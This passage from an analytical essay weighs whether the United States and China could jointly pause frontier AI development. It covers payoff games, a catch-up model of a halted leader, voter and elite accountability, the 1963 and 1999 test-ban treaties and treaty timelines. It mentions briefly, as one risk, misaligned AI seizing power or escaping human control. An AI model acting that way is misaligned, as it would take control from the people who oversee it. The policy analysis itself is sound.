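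The second premise compares that outcome with the dangers of haste. Rendall and colleagues quote a Cold War slogan, "Better dead than Red", to show how officials could accept a high risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes, one of which is misaligned AI seizing power. Solving alignment would not by itself prevent the other four: misuse of AI that works as intended, preventive war, smaller disruptions that accumulate until society breaks down, and a gradual, unplanned handover of control.

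It is hard to know how likely preventive war is. Both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either attacking the other over activity that looks harmless. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, over which the two countries could already go to war.

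Some proponents of racing say it helps safety, because researchers need the most capable models to study and will eventually need them as assistants. This is partly right, but researchers also need time with each model. If racing doubles the speed of development, they have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. A test that reveals a dangerous capability is also of little use if competition prevents anyone from stopping.

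A better defence of racing is that most of these dangers exist even if your own country holds back. If a Chinese AI escapes human control, an American pause will not have protected Americans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of this. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, but they consider such certainty unrealistic. Much of their argument therefore depends on whether the rival would stop.

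### Would China keep going?

The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is weaker than American politicians often suggest. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services, not to reach AGI. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". The US hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

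Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China as a fast follower that will tolerate being a year or two behind in models if it can put AI into robots, drones and missile systems sooner. It also suggests that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence. If so, they have little reason to race for it, but they also have little reason to give anything up for a pause meant to prevent a danger they don't see.

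China's leaders could change their minds as the technology improves, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the United States could persuade them to by racing. A country also doesn't need to believe in superintelligence to overtake a leader that has stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* puts China 6 to 8 months behind in mid-2026 and says China is using every means available to stay that close. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it obtained illicitly from American labs. This suggests that China would keep going if the United States stopped alone, but it is weak evidence of how China would respond to an offer to stop together.

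The last premise, that the United States can win, depends partly on how each country uses its computing power. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put US computing power at five times China's but the US lead at only three to six months, because many companies and other users share the US computing power. China could catch up or move ahead by concentrating more of its chips in a single project.

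Aschenbrenner's plan also requires the United States, after reaching superintelligence first, to use its position to impose international safety rules. Rendall and colleagues object that China would have to refrain from attacking beforehand, and then either accept the rules or lose a confrontation in which American losses were bearable. The American government would also have to want strict safety rules once it had won, and its power might tempt a would-be dictator at home.

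A government that doubts it can win the race might instead threaten to stop anyone from winning. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed such a system in 2025 and called it mutually assured AI malfunction. Each power would be ready to sabotage, hack or, as a last resort, bomb a rival's superintelligence project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain time but probably wouldn't last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually make huge data centers unnecessary, and if projects became too secure to hack, states could threaten them only with missiles.

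### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change one payoff at a time to show how their objections affect the game. Each row gives one country's payoffs, and the other country's are the same.

| View of the race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Haste is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
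| A lead is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has its own benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant choice in the third row, but this is barely true. A country that is certain its rival will hold back does equally well either way, and a country with any doubt does better to race. Only the fourth row is an assurance game. With its numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. That figure is just an illustration, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters. The change to an assurance game depends on raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, and they leave open how likely the necessary cooperation is.

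Another example shows why it matters how likely a disaster is and whom it would hurt. Suppose a government values dominating its rival at 10, a balance of power at 6, domination by its rival at 2 and a disaster at 0. If both countries race and avoid disaster, each has an even chance of dominating the other, so the average value is 6. A disaster would destroy both countries, and its probability *q* is the same whether one or both race.

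- If the rival stops, stopping is worth 6 and racing is worth 10(1 − *q*). Stopping is better when *q* is above 40%.
- If the rival races, stopping is worth 2(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 6(1 − *q*). Racing is better unless disaster is certain.

This is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of disaster is below 40% and an assurance game if it is higher. But even a government that expects disaster will keep racing if its rival does, because stopping alone doesn't protect it. It would do better to stop alone only if that made the world much safer. For example, if one country racing creates a 10% chance of disaster, a second country does better to stay out only if joining would raise that chance above 70%. If a disaster would strike only the country that caused it, a government that thought one likely enough would stop whatever its rival did.

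The threshold also depends on the value of winning. If dominance is worth 7 instead of 10, perhaps because a lead is less decisive than people think, the threshold falls from 40% to about 14%. Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity is entirely below 40%, but the range includes 14%. So two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about which game the countries are playing if they value dominance differently.

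Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that abstract talk of arms races explains much. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) notes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and asks what exactly stops people this rich, powerful and capable from arranging a mutual pause. China's leader would also have to agree, so Grace asks whether they have no way to contact him or nothing he wants.

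The four executives can't commit their governments to a joint stop, and competition law limits what they can promise one another. They would need a way to check compliance, probably including access to Chinese data centers. An executive who trusts only their own company with superintelligence may also prefer racing to stopping together. These obstacles don't show that an agreement is impossible, and some could be tested by offering Chinese leaders specific terms. If they refused, their reasons would be better evidence of their intentions than more speculation.

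### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a country six months ahead would probably keep its lead for more than six months after stopping, which is longer than it might expect. A follower makes part of its progress by copying the leader, and once the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions that rivals can copy a breakthrough through gossip between researchers, through staff who change jobs, or by reconstructing it from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Companies can also train their models on the outputs of a rival's model, which is called distillation.

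The simplest version of Gan's calculation has three steps.

1. Let *G* be the gap in capability between the two countries. Each month, the follower closes a fixed amount *a* through its own research and a fixed share δ of the remaining gap by copying. The gap therefore shrinks at a rate of *a* + δ*G* per month.
2. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*₀, the time the follower needs to close it is

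   *T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*₀/*a*).

3. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, it was *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀) months behind. *T* is always longer than this if the follower does any copying, because the follower slows down as the gap closes.

Suppose the follower is six months behind, the gap is 100 units, copying closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 units. The formula then gives these figures:

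| Months after the halt | Gap left | Monthly gain from copying | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up. But the gap closes fastest at the beginning, and more than two-thirds of it is gone after six months, so a leader that wants to bargain from a position of strength should do so early.

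Gan took the 12 months and the six-month lag as assumptions from the AI Futures Project, and calculated from them that copying would account for about 80% of the follower's progress at the time of the halt. If the follower is eight months behind, that share falls to 58%, and if it is four months behind, it rises to 94%. Nobody has measured the true share. Without copying, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of six months. Gan's fuller model, which also includes growing computing power and AI that speeds up research, gives 4.4 months for a follower that has as much computing power as the leader and no need to copy.

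The amount of copying therefore matters, but it is disputed. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that theft and distillation explain most Chinese advances. Researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. These figures show that China could do a great deal alone, but not how much of its current frontier progress it makes without copying.

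Gan also considers a leader that slows down without stopping. In the example, the two countries were each advancing by 16.7 units a month before the halt. The follower eventually overtakes the leader only if the leader slows to less than 3.4 units a month, about a fifth of its old speed. But any slowdown shrinks the gap, so the leader would have less time to spare if it later needed to halt.

### The dispute over going first

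The AI Futures Project wants the United States to start slowing AI development before it has an agreement with China. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. They think Washington could require this slowdown now with very little preparation, and should turn it into an international arrangement as soon as it can.

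By December, Lifland was recommending that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American development should resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead would last, so the pause in this plan can't replace an agreement.

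In a ChinaTalk interview before the 2026 essays, Amodei called it "absolutely correct" that China would "just jump ahead and beat us" if America slowed down. He now favours some slowing, but only as much as America's lead over China allows. Anthropic has also argued that a larger lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety, so it thinks the United States should strengthen its position before seeking cooperation.

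Part of this disagreement is about whether China's incentives fit an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, an American pause could reassure China enough to join, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would only let China gain ground while the US paused and give it a reason to drag out the talks. A short pause with a published end date would limit how much ground the US could lose, but it would also do less to reassure China.

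Gan's fuller model gives some support to both sides. It assumes that a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the risk falls to 29%, close to the 27% from a joint pause of the same length. But if the leader pauses alone for longer than that, the follower overtakes it, whereas a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%. In this model, the leader can get most of the benefit of a one-year pause without an agreement, but it needs an agreement to pause for much longer.

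These percentages are only illustrations, and the comparison depends heavily on assuming that the first country to finish also makes the other's AI safe. If both countries complete their programs, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. Assuming that both finish seems more cautious, since it's hard to see how the winner would make a rival power's AI safe without the rival's cooperation.

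How rivals slow down can matter as much as who goes first. For the long run, Lifland and colleagues prefer a cap on risk, such as a rule that no company may create more than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. When Gan applies a monthly risk ceiling to the leader alone, the overall risk rises from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and this lets a less careful follower catch up. The same rule could work much better if both countries adopted it.

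Most proposed safety rules would slow American companies far less than a pause would. Astral Codex Ten estimates that these rules would affect the race with China by perhaps 1% or 2%, while the United States has a tenfold advantage in computing power. It also notes that most people who want a full pause want a mutual one. The fear of losing to China is therefore a serious objection to stopping alone for a year or more, but not to modest rules.

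A country considering a pause can also protect its lead beforehand. In Gan's fuller model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Halving the rate at which it copies the leader extends that to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of its research capacity, a rough stand-in for restricting its chips, extends it to only 13.3. Better security at American labs would therefore be useful whether or not the United States paused first, and it doesn't depend on China's consent.

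## What leaders risk at home by agreeing to stop

A leader who agrees to a pause has to get a foreign government to keep its side of the agreement and also has to survive the decision at home. Surviving at home depends on accountability, meaning who can remove or punish the leader, and for what. In a democracy those people include voters, legislators, donors and the leader's own party, while in a one-party state they are mostly senior officials and military officers.

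A pause is hard to defend to any of these people because the losses are immediate and visible, while the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen. Builders cancel data centers, share prices fall, and a rival may announce a better model. Suppose a pause lowers the chance of a disaster during a leader's term from 5% to 3%. If 100 leaders agreed to a pause, all of them would bear the losses. Ninety-five would have seen no disaster anyway, and three would see one despite the pause and be blamed for both the disaster and the losses. The pause would prevent a disaster for the other two, but they couldn't prove it.

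### Voters and disaster prevention

There is good evidence on how American voters treat this kind of decision, though it comes from floods and storms. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined election results, disaster damage and federal spending for nearly all of the roughly 3,100 US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, which the government pays after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose, allowing for the county's usual politics and for national swings in each election.

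Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share in a county by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly $27,000 for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in total.

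Politicians spent accordingly. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Voters didn't reward preparedness projects even when they began and ended within one presidential term, which doesn't fit the explanation that voters ignored preparedness because the benefits arrived under a later president. They didn't reward unusually large projects either. Relief spending won votes when it went to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, but not when it went to shared needs such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for a pause, which protects everyone at once and pays no one individually.

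Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. In two large national surveys, most respondents wanted more spending on it even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and they favoured hypothetical candidates who offered prevention over those who offered relief. Ballot measures to fund disaster prevention have also passed about as often as other ballot measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters don't hear about prevention, partly because politicians wrongly assume nobody is interested and so don't publicise it.

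The two findings are compatible because Healy and Malhotra measured votes, and voters can't reward a levee they have never heard of. A national pause on AI would be widely reported, so more voters would know about it. But they would also hear about its costs, and unlike a levee, a pause would stop a large industry from growing.

A disaster can make people value prevention for a while. Experts had been warning about California's levees well before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. The year after the storm, 64% of California voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood defences. In New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006, but by mid-2008 only 2% of voters ranked flood protection as their main rebuilding concern. If public interest in AI accidents fades as quickly, a leader who wants to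 use an accident to justify a pause has perhaps a year or two, less time than many treaties take to negotiate.

### Two negotiations at once

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game. A leader negotiates with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at another, and a deal must be acceptable at both. Putnam uses "win-set" to mean all the deals that a country's domestic groups would approve. Two countries can reach an agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

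Suppose countries A and B both want to pause AI development and have settled everything except how many times a year A's inspectors may visit B's data centers. B's security officials will accept at most 20 visits. Each of the 100 members of A's legislature has a minimum number of visits they will accept, so the lowest number that can pass depends on how many votes A's constitution requires.

| Votes required in A | Fewest visits that can pass | Terms both countries accept |
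|---|---|---|
| 51 | 8 | 8 to 20 |
| 67 | 16 | 16 to 20 |
| 75 | 24 | None |

Raising the requirement from 51 votes to 67 helps A's negotiator, who can now truthfully tell B that A's legislature will reject anything below 16 visits. American diplomats made this argument in the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, repeatedly warning that the treaty would need 67 senators. But if A requires 75 votes, there is no deal, even though at least 67 legislators would vote for 20 visits and both leaders want an agreement.

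In the prisoner's dilemma, a player breaks an agreement because they gain by breaking it. Putnam adds the case of involuntary defection, in which a leader makes a promise in good faith and then can't get it approved. The foreign partner ends up in the same position either way and may find it hard to tell which has happened, since a leader who has changed their mind can blame the legislature.

The people who have to approve a deal compare it with having no deal. The less they expect to suffer without one, the more they can demand, and the smaller the win-set, the range of deals they would approve. A legislator who expects a catastrophe from AI will accept an imperfect pause, while one who thinks the danger is imaginary sees nothing to lose by voting against it. Groups that would bear concentrated losses also tend to have more influence over ratification. A chip maker that would lose billions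 of dollars in sales will follow every clause of an agreement, but most of the people made safer by the agreement will not.

Domestic division can sometimes help leaders reach an agreement. At the 1978 Bonn summit, President Jimmy Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels, West Germany promised a larger economic stimulus, and Japan promised faster growth. Each government contained a minority that already wanted the policy its partners were demanding, and foreign pressure let that minority win. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant but privately favoured the stimulus. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could play a similar role to those minorities in an AI agreement, as could officials in either government who worry about losing control of the technology.

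### The test ban vote of 1999

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. On October 13, 1999, 51 senators voted against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, while 48 voted in favour and one voted "present".

President Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, in September 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to move it forward for two years because he wanted the Senate to deal with other treaties first. While Democrats kept demanding a vote, the Republican senator Jon Kyl quietly recruited opponents. By the time the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered a vote at the end of September 1999, Kyl had more than enough senators to defeat the treaty.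 The Democrats accepted, then discovered they would lose. Clinton asked for a postponement and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one, but a few Republicans insisted on holding the vote.

The opponents had serious arguments. They said that other countries could hide small explosions, and that the United States could not be sure its ageing weapons would work without testing them. Six former defence secretaries opposed the treaty, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several predecessors supported it. But partisanship also played a part, since the Senate had acquitted Clinton in his impeachment trial only eight months earlier, and just four Republicans voted for the treaty.

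About four in five Americans supported the test ban in polls that year, but senators had little reason to fear a backlash for rejecting it. The United States had not tested a weapon since 1992 and Clinton said it would not resume, so nothing visibly changed when the treaty failed. In Putnam's terms, the cost of no agreement was close to zero. Other countries lost more, because the treaty can't enter into force without American ratification.

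A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude from this episode that an American president's signature is a weaker commitment than it appears. The episode also suggests that a president who wants a pause should count Senate votes before negotiating and involve likely opponents early enough to learn which terms they could accept. A president can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote by making an executive agreement instead of a treaty, but the next president can abandon it more easily.

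### When breaking a promise is costly

The risk of punishment at home can also make a leader's promises more believable. This idea comes from research on military threats. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon argued that leaders face "audience costs" at home when they make a public threat and then back down. Because a leader would be punished for bluffing, an opponent has more reason to take the threat seriously.

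Real crises are poor tests of this theory, because leaders who expect a heavy punishment for backing down from a threat will avoid making one. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by using survey experiments. Respondents read about a foreign country invading its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out of the conflict, and others that the president threatened to intervene but then did nothing. Although the outcome was the same, approval was 16 percentage points lower when the president had made the threat.

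A pause is a promise not to do something, so a closer test is *Backing Out or Backing In?*, by Levy, McKoy and colleagues. In 2014 they ran a similar experiment online with 2,226 Americans and added a president who promised to stay out of the conflict and then sent troops. The sample was younger, more educated and more male than the country as a whole.

| What the president did | Approval | Approval if the president cited new information |
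|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out, and did | 51% | Not tested |
| Threatened to intervene, then stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened to intervene, and did | 53% | Not tested |
| Promised to stay out, then intervened | 41% | 51% |

The president lost 12 points for breaking the promise to stay out and 22 points for dropping the threat. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now". So a promise to pause may constrain a leader less than a threat does, unless it states exactly what the country will not do and until when.

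A leader's public promise to stop could help rivals stop together. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country might get 3 if both stop, 4 if it continues while the other stops, 1 if both continue and 0 if it stops alone. If its leader has publicly promised to stop and would lose 1.5 at home for breaking the promise, continuing while the rival stops is worth only 2.5 to the leader. That is less than the 3 from stopping together, so the leader prefers to keep the promise.

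If the rival cheats, the leader's best choice depends on whether voters accept that as an excuse for restarting. If they do, restarting is worth 1 and staying stopped is worth 0, so the leader restarts. The two countries are then in an assurance game, in which each will stop if it trusts the other to. If voters punish every broken promise alike, restarting is worth −0.5 and the leader does better to stay stopped, so the rival could cheat without provoking a response.

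A promise is therefore useful when voters will punish a leader for breaking it without good reason. The experiment suggests that this is hard to arrange. When the president cited new information, approval for intervening after a promise to stay out was 51%, not detectably different from the 53% for carrying out a threat. Respondents had no evidence of their own to judge the excuse by. A president who wanted to end a pause early could say that intelligence showed the rival cheating, and might lose almost no public support. Inspectors whom both sides trust would make this harder, because they could tell the public whether the claim was true.

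Surveys may also exaggerate audience costs. Researchers who looked for them in actual crises since 1945 found few examples. Leaders usually avoid such clear threats, and voters seem to care more about whether they like a policy than whether it matches an earlier statement. None of this evidence concerns a technology, and a restarted training run would probably upset fewer people than a war would, at least at first.

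### Trump, donors and voters in 2026

President Donald Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 show how much latitude an American leader has on AI. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). About two weeks later he hosted the heads of the main AI companies as they signed a voluntary safety accord, praised their "self-policing" and vowed not to "stifle" the technology. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) wrote that Trump increasingly treated American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

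On October 4 Trump announced a task force on AI led by the national intelligence director. In early November, around the time of the midterm elections, he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

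Over these two months, Trump moved from dismissing the danger to accepting that somebody should manage it. But he never accepted a slowdown, and he kept returning to the fear of falling behind China. None of his statements was precise enough for anybody to accuse him of breaking it later. He can therefore change course, including towards a pause, but a foreign government can learn little from what he says.

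The Constitution bars Trump from running for president again, so voters can punish him only through his party. Concern for his legacy could lead him to keep going, if he wants to be remembered for winning the AI race, or to stop, if he would rather be remembered for the agreement that made AI safe. As a Republican known to be sceptical of regulation, he might also find it easier than Clinton did to reach 67 Senate votes, because the senators most likely to object would belong to his own party.

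Members of Congress have to worry more about the next election, and therefore about money. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums), with more than $100 million. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. A few million dollars can dominate the advertising in a congressional primary. Such a group can also influence politicians it never attacks, if they see what happened to a colleague.

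But the industry isn't united. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's legislative proposals, including mandatory testing of the most powerful models by outside experts. This spending makes it safer for a politician to support regulation. It probably gives less protection to a politician who wants a full pause, which Amodei opposes.

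American voters are much more cautious about AI than one might guess from these sums. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults which of two goals the government should prioritize. Keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly, was chosen by 80%, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer rules, by 9%. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults. In it, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it, and 5% wanted it as fast as possible.

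Both surveys came before the break-ins and the calls for pacing in the summer of 2026, so opinion may have shifted. More importantly, neither question described the choice a president would face. "More slowly" could mean a few weeks of testing or several years of nothing new. The questions also didn't mention China, lost jobs or falling pension funds, and support for a pause would probably have been lower if they had. The polls suggest that few Americans would object in principle to slowing down. They don't show that anyone would vote for or against a member of Congress because of it, and the test ban was about as popular in 1999, when the Senate rejected it.

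Amodei thinks public hostility to data centers is largely an outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI. A politician could respond by blocking a local data center, which is visible and wins votes in the district, without doing anything about the most dangerous models.

Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested in an Associated Press story that people should judge AI companies as they judge airlines, which succeed by arriving on time and not crashing. Airlines get credit for avoiding disasters, but passengers can compare them with airlines that have crashed, and a safe flight is useful in itself. Slower AI development would be easier to defend if people could see what they gained from it, for instance through regular published tests showing that newer models were harder to misuse.

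### What China's leaders have to lose

Chinese voters can't remove Xi Jinping, the general secretary of the Communist Party, but other party officials might be able to. Weeks (2008) argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that most authoritarian leaders depend on a small elite that can punish them. For the elite, removing a leader is like the stag hunt, because each official will join a plot if enough others do, but one who acts alone may end up in prison. A plot is harder to organize if the leader can spy on colleagues and control their careers. In 1964, Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev after securing the support of the KGB, which he did not personally control. Stalin did control the secret police, and his colleagues never removed him.

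Weeks found that in military disputes democracies were no better at making their threats believable than most authoritarian governments. The main exceptions were personalist regimes, where the leader can stop the elite from organising; some monarchies; and governments too new or unstable for outsiders to judge who could remove whom.

China is somewhere between these types, and it has moved towards personal rule. The roughly 200 full members of the party's Central Committee formally elect the general secretary, but Xi has filled the top posts with allies, had the presidential term limit abolished in 2018, and purged some of the country's most senior generals. The next party congress, due in 2027, will show whether he can stay on for a fourth term. If Weeks is right, Xi could agree to a pause with less fear of a revolt than an American president would have, but he could also end one with less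 fear, so the United States would have less reason to trust his promise.

The Chinese Communist Party still watches public opinion. In late November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against the government's strict COVID controls, and within weeks it had dropped most of them. The protests weren't the only reason, since the controls were also failing by then and damaging the economy. But the reversal shows that the leadership can abandon a major policy quickly when continuing looks more dangerous at home than stopping.

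Economic growth is probably the largest domestic reason for China to keep developing AI. The party has long justified its rule partly by making people richer, which has become harder since the property market slumped. In August 2025 the government published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims to have AI devices and agents in very wide use by 2027 and almost everywhere by 2030. Officials responsible for meeting such targets would resist a pause that put them out of reach.

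However, factories and hospitals could keep using existing models during a pause on training the most capable ones. Because Chinese policy emphasizes spreading AI through the economy, the leadership might lose less growth from a narrow pause than American investors would. Rapid automation also carries a political risk. China's unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, was almost 19% in August 2025, and the party would not welcome a technology that suddenly removed many entry-level jobs.

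In China, a pause could also look like surrender. The Communist Party tells citizens that the United States is trying to contain China, and American export controls on chips fit that story. Agreeing to stop while the US was ahead could seem like accepting second place permanently. Chinese leaders would find it easier to defend a deal that loosened some restrictions or visibly treated the two countries as equals, though either provision might lose votes in the US Senate.

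Chinese officials have said more about human control of AI than Americans often assume. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, says AI should always remain under human control. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for it to be safe, reliable and controllable.

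These statements don't show that China supports a pause. None of them commits it to stop developing anything, and a government that censors the internet may use "controllable" to mean that AI must not undermine the party. But a Chinese leader who did want to stop could use them to present the decision as something the party had always said rather than a concession to Washington.

### When the public forced a stop

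Accountability can also push leaders toward stopping, as it did during the campaign against nuclear fallout. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom later died. Over the next few years, scientists found that radioactive strontium from tests was entering milk and building up in children's bones. Researchers in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth in 1958 to measure it, and parents sent in thousands. In November 1961, after the nuclear powers had resumed testing, tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day protest called Women Strike for Peace.

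The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19, with 25 Republicans in favour. The protests weren't enough by themselves. Leaders had faced them for years without signing a treaty, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both sides. President John F. Kennedy also worked hard for the votes and encouraged a citizens' committee that campaigned for the treaty across the country.

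The 1963 test ban had two advantages over the one voted on in 1999. First, without a treaty in 1963 there would be more fallout in the milk, and a parent who had never thought about arms control could understand this and blame a senator for it. By 1999 the United States had already stopped testing, so a vote in favour would not have made anyone's child safer the next day. Second, cheating was easier to detect in 1963, since explosions in the atmosphere leave radioactive debris that other countries can collect, while opponents in 1999 could point to small underground tests that might go unnoticed.

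The 1963 treaty also required much less of the people who could block it. It still allowed underground testing, and Kennedy won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising to continue those tests vigorously, to maintain the weapons laboratories and to stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty therefore eliminated most of the fallout, which the public could see, while the arms race continued.

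AI had produced some visible failures by late 2026, but they were more like computer crime than like fallout contaminating milk. Few voters had suffered from the break-in at Hugging Face. If a later accident hurts large numbers of people, politicians may face as much pressure as they did over fallout. The 1963 treaty suggests that they would first seek an agreement that removed the visible harm and let the companies and the military carry on with the rest. For AI, this could mean banning the kind of product that caused the accident while developers continued to train more powerful models in private.

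## Why international agreements take years

The American, British and Soviet governments started discussing a nuclear test ban in 1958 but didn't agree on one until 1963. Negotiators finished the text that year in less than two weeks, and it was in force by October. Rivals who wanted to pause AI together could face a similar five-year wait, which is a very long time in AI development.

### From agenda to amendment

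A treaty usually goes through seven stages, and any of them can cause delay.

1. Governments put the problem on the agenda of an international body. Those that benefit from the status quo try to keep it off. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, four years before formal talks began.
2. They agree on a mandate, which sets out what the negotiators may discuss. A government that expects to dislike the result can insist on adding other subjects or excluding the important ones.
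3. Delegates negotiate the text. They put disputed words in square brackets, which often stay until a government sends its delegates new instructions. At one point the draft of the 1996 test ban contained more than a thousand brackets.
4. Governments sign. This is often quick, but a state that has signed only has to avoid undermining the treaty's purpose. It doesn't have to comply with the terms yet.
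5. Each state ratifies the treaty. Its legislature may be divided or busy, and may have to pass new laws before the country can comply.
6. The treaty enters into force once enough states, or the right ones, have ratified it.
7. The members amend it when circumstances change, which can mean going through most of the earlier stages again. An amendment normally binds only the states that ratify it.

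Estimates of how long an international agreement takes depend on which stages they include. The advocacy group KEI, responding to the US government's claim that treaties take a very long time, counted only the time spent negotiating the text. For the treaties it lists, this was generally less than four years and often less than two. These figures leave out talks that never produced a text.

Trade talks also take longer when more countries take part, according to *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose, 2012), which analysed 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. There is less research on how long arms agreements wait for approval once negotiated. Onderco and Vignoli (2025) describe their study, *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, as the first comprehensive one on the subject.

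Individual treaties vary enormously:

| Subject of the treaty | Negotiating the text | From opening for signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting nuclear accidents | 2 months (1986) | 1 month |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 9 months (1986–87) | 15 months |
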